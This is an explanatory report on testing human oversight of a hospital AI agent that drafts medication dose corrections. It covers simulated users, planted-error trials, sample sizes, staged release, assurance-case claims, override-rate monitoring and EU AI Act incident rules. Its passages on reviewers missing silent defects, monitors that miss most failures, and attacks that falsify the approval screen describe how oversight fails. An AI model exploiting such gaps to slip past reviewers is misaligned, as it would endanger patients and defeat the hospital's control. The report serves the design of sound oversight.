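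To cover more cases, developers often have a language model play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely each simulator resembled the people, the best scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. Simulated customers gave all their information at the start and were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they adjusted without complaint where a person would have objected. As a result, the agent looked more successful than it was with people. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

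Test results also depend on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing this model shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The models were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

A simulated nurse would probably write a complete fault report, but a real one may write "para susp wrong again" at 4 a.m. The hospital can therefore use simulation to look for failures but not to estimate how often they will occur. Replaying old fault reports gives more realistic input. The simulated people in both studies were customers asking for help, so neither study tested whether a model can stand in for a reviewer.

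### Trials with real reviewers

*Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* argues that a study can judge a combination of person and tool only if people have to respond to the tool. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran such a study of oversight itself. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent:

- In two tasks, the agent's code was correct.
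- In two, it had a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not detect.
- In two, it had a defect that made the checks fail.

The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

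Task order seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results.

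These results suggest that the hospital's trial should count the planted errors that reviewers reject and ignore how confident the reviewers feel. It should place the errors at random, because an obvious one may alert the reviewer to the next. If the hospital repeats the trial soon after giving feedback, part of any improvement may come from the feedback and may not last.

The participants were 19 to 35 years old and wrote code that nobody would use. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying on artificial tasks. This criticism also applies to Yan's experiment with permission rules, in which people supervised a simulated day. In that experiment, automatic review by a model blocked 14.5 percentage points more of the unwanted actions than users' own rules did (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 25.8). The hospital should run its trial with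 its own pharmacists, on ordinary shifts and in the tool they normally use.

### How many errors to plant

The hospital's quarterly trial has 29 wrong drafts, enough to show that reviewers miss fewer than 10%. For a stricter limit, let p be the highest acceptable miss rate and n the number of planted errors. Reviewers who miss exactly a share p will catch all n with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%:

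(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

With p = 5%, the trial needs 59 planted errors with none missed, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. Using 58 is just too few, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1%. For a limit of 1%, the trial needs 299 planted errors with none missed.

With 7.3 dangerous drafts a year that no automatic check stops, one gets through about every three years at a miss rate of 5%, and about every 14 years at 1%. Because such a mistake can kill, the hospital will probably want to use the 299 planted drafts, which it could do in a year by planting 75 a quarter.

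Good reviewers are more likely to pass a larger trial that allows a few misses. The table lists trials that each support the 5% limit and shows how often reviewers with a true miss rate of 1% would pass them.

| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

Some planted errors are harder to catch than others, and the result for one can affect the next, though the calculation assumes otherwise. A reviewer who has just caught an error may read the next drafts more carefully, and a tired reviewer may miss several in a row. A common correction divides the number of drafts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of drafts per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. If each reviewer reads ten drafts and ρ is assumed to be 0.1, 59 drafts count as about 31. Catching every planted error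 would then show that the miss rate is below about 9%, rather than 5%.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Research on visual search supports the concern that reviewers do better when planted errors are frequent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% increased the miss rate fourfold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there.

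Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. The majority vote of seven students missed even more. If three people each independently catch an error with probability q, a majority of them catches it with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is only 0.35 when q = 0.4. The hospital should therefore let any single reviewer reject a draft. Three such reviewers would then catch 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the errors, though they would also reject more correct drafts.

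An estimated one in 1,000 drafts is dangerous, but 75 planted errors a quarter would make up about 4% of all drafts. Planting errors at the estimated rate would remove this difference, but it would take about 41 years to reach 299 planted errors.

Airports deal with this by making planted errors a permanent part of screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how they project pictures of weapons and bombs onto X-ray images of real bags, which makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. A field experiment by Epping and colleagues supports the idea. On a medical labelling platform, 290 people classified blood cells and received feedback on the third of them that had known answers. When the share of cancerous cells in that third was raised from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the rest,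 where the share stayed at 20%, but they also raised more false alarms.

The hospital should therefore plant errors all year at a steady rate. This may not be the best way to find more errors, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

### Releasing the system in stages

A staged release exposes few patients while the hospital is still learning.

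| Stage | What happens | What the hospital learns | What it cannot learn yet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow mode | The agent drafts corrections that no reviewer sees, while staff repair the faults by hand. | how often drafts are wrong on real reports | how reviewers respond to them |
| Limited use | Pharmacists review drafts for one group of medicines, and a second pharmacist rechecks every approval. | how reviewers treat real drafts | the effect of routine and heavy load |
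| Full use | The agent drafts corrections for all medicines in its scope. | how habits develop and which rare errors occur | whether the results will hold after the next change |

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital evaluation that began in shadow mode, in which radiologists could not see the AI's output, so it could not bias them or delay anyone's care. The results went into the safety case that the English health service requires when an organisation introduces health software. Because users do not see the output, shadow mode produces no evidence about automation bias. *TRIAGE* recommends shadow mode for detecting changes in the data or in the reliability of the model's probabilities, and a trial with visible output for measuring changes in decisions.

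The hospital can calculate how long shadow mode should last. To show with 95% confidence that the automatic checks would miss a dangerous dose in at most one draft in 1,000, it needs 2,995 drafts with no such miss. At 20 drafts a night, that takes 150 nights. According to a review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, silent trials in healthcare have no formal guidance, so the hospital will have to set its own rules for moving to the next stage.

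### Joining the safety and security claims

The hospital can bring all this evidence together in its assurance case. Adigun and colleagues derive the claims for their robot from its risk model. The claim that the robot meets a goal, such as avoiding contact, rests on a claim that the risk of each harmful event is acceptable in a given situation, and simulations supply the evidence. A fragment for the hospital might look like this:

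| | Claim | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Through error alone, a dangerous dose limit drafted by the agent goes live at most once in about 14 years. | claims 2 to 5 |
| 2 | At most one draft in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose that the automatic checks let through. | 2,995 drafts in shadow mode without one |
| 3 | Reviewers miss at most 1% of such drafts. | 299 planted errors, none missed |
| 4 | The reviewer's screen shows the exact change that the database will write. | tests with a false description and an altered digit |
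| 5 | Only pharmacists can edit the reference list. | inspection of permissions and a simulated attack |

Claims 2 and 3 are about safety, and claims 4 and 5 are mainly about security. At 7,300 drafts a year, multiplying the limits in claims 2 and 3 gives the 14 years in claim 1. Claims 2 and 3 are valid only if claims 4 and 5 are true. Reviewers who catch 299 errors when the screen is accurate might catch none if an attacker controls it. An attacker who can edit the reference list can also make the automatic checks accept a dangerous dose. Gleirscher and colleagues mention a technical report, IEC TR 63069, that recommends the same arrangement, with the safety analysis inside a security perimeter.

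Claim 1 covers only errors because the hospital cannot estimate how often someone will attack. Attacks need a separate claim, for example that a stolen ward login is not enough to change a dose.

The fragment also exposes weaknesses. Claims 2 and 3 each have 95% confidence, so the hospital can be only 90% confident that both are true. Multiplying the figures in the two claims assumes that reviewers catch the agent's real errors as often as the planted ones. If they catch real errors less often, the claim of 14 years is too optimistic. The hospital should write this assumption into the case.

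### Signs that a requirement is failing

Gleirscher and colleagues describe the task during operation as ensuring that the system does not violate earlier assurance claims. To do this, the hospital can track the share of drafts that reviewers reject (the override rate), the time they take to approve a draft, and the number of near misses, which are wrong approvals that somebody notices before they harm a patient.

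The override rate is easy to misread. If the agent errs in a share e of drafts, and reviewers miss a share m of the errors and reject a share w of the correct drafts, then

override rate = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)w

| | e | m | w | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 2% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Reviewers become careless | 2% | 60% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| A new model makes fewer errors | 0.5% | 10% | 1% | 1.4% |

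A fall to about half the original rate could therefore mean that reviewers have stopped reading or that the agent has improved. Planted errors can distinguish the two, because only careless reviewers would miss more of them.

Approval time is ambiguous in a similar way. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a silent defect took nearly twice as long as those who did not, so faster approval may mean less careful checking. But a pharmacist may also work faster because the drafts are simpler. Activity is a worse measure, because a tool that counted keystrokes might have rated the participants who fixed the defect as inattentive. They spent more of their time not typing (62%, against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

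The number of near misses can rise because the system is getting worse or because staff are reporting more of them. Waiting for complaints is not enough. In the conversations that *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examined, a monitor that looked only for open signs such as complaints and corrections would have caught 12% of the failures. The hospital should therefore look for errors itself:

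> Each month, a second pharmacist shall recheck 50 approved drafts chosen at random. If the override rate or the median approval time falls more than a third below its starting value, the hospital shall recheck every approval until it finds the reason.

Both values, fifty and a third, are invented. A third may be too sensitive, because 600 drafts a month would produce only about 17 rejections at the starting rate, and that number will vary by chance.

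### Reporting incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The provider normally has 15 days to report after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the distributor or importer and the authorities. If the hospital's software is a medical device, most of these reports fall under the medical device rules instead. For a leak of patient details, the General Data Protection Regulation normally gives the hospital 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

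A wrong dose limit that a nurse notices in time is not a serious incident under Article 73. The hospital therefore needs its own rule for near misses, and staff need a reason to use it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can lead them to stop reporting. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that people also stay silent because they fear seeming incompetent or negative.

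> Staff may report a near miss without giving their name. For each report, the hospital shall keep the draft, the model's version, a copy of the approval screen and the log entries. Nobody shall update the agent until the hospital has saved all four.

The last sentence matters because a supplier may want to fix the fault at once. Article 73 likewise forbids a provider from changing a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Stopping the agent is still possible.

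### When to test again

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier replaces the model or alters its instructions. | how often drafts are wrong, which errors occur, resistance to attack | a shadow run, the planted errors and the attack tests |
| The agent takes on new medicines or types of fault. | all results from the old task | a staged release for the new part |
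| Reviewers leave, shifts change or the load grows. | the miss rate | the planted errors, with the new staff or load |
| Someone redesigns the approval screen. | the miss rate and the accuracy of the display | the planted errors and the display tests |
| Nothing obvious changes for three months. | the miss rate, because habits change | the planted errors |

Changes to the task can look harmless but make a system unsafe. At the National Academies' workshop, Missy Cummings of George Mason University gave the example of Cruise, which expanded into San Francisco without training its self-driving cars enough on articulated buses. With a robot, changing a single setting can create a hazard, as when a faster conveyor belt brought a worker's hand into the protective zone.

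Changing what the AI does can also change the staff's work. Banks describes a call centre that automated its easy calls. Employees were left with only difficult work and became more stressed and anxious. If the hospital lets its agent merge duplicates on its own, its engineers lose their easy cases in the same way.

Model updates cause the greatest difficulty. The 299 planted errors take a year to collect, but a supplier may replace the model several times in that year. The hospital can combine results from before and after an update only if it can argue that the new model makes similar mistakes. It could require the supplier to keep the old version available, but that version may have a security flaw. The hospital could also run the new model in shadow mode on stored fault reports and compare its drafts with the old model's. If the new model makes the same kinds of errors, and no more often,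 the reviewers' earlier results are probably still relevant.

The test results for claims 4 and 5 remain valid after a model update, because those tests concern the database and the approval tool, which stay the same whichever model writes the drafts. The more requirements the hospital enforces through ordinary software, the less it has to retest. Under a related rule in the AI Act, a high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and the first assessment covered do not count as substantial modifications.

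Reviewers' habits can also change without an update. David Bates of Harvard University told the workshop that he expects people to oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. A better model could therefore weaken the review that the assurance case relies on. It is hard to predict from existing research how fast this happens, because only 11 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed observed people for more than one episode. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* also found limited direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

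### The cost to the people being watched

Most of these measurements also record how individuals work. The approval log shows how fast each pharmacist reads and at what hour, and the tests with planted errors show which errors each pharmacist missed. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University told the workshop about students in an AI-based surgical training programme who feared that the system would record their mistakes. They performed unnaturally, which made the training less effective. Pharmacists who fear the log might leave drafts open to look careful or reject anything doubtful, which would distort the hospital's measurements.

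More intrusive sensors would not necessarily give better evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart and breathing signals with a watch. Neither gaze nor the heart and breathing measures reliably distinguished tasks in which people fixed the defect from tasks in which they did not. Time spent on the task was more informative, and the approval tool already records it. In the EU, the AI Act also bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.

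The hospital can reduce the harm by deciding in advance who sees what:

> The hospital shall report the results of planted errors for the reviewers as a group. Only the reviewer and a trainer shall see individual results, and nobody shall use them for pay or discipline. The hospital shall delete them after 12 months unless an incident investigation needs them.

Group results can hide a careless reviewer, but individual results from a small trial would not reliably identify that person. If six pharmacists share 59 planted errors, each sees about ten, and someone who catches all ten could still have a true miss rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Judging each pharmacist against the 5% limit would require at least 59 planted errors per person and a much more detailed record of each person's work.
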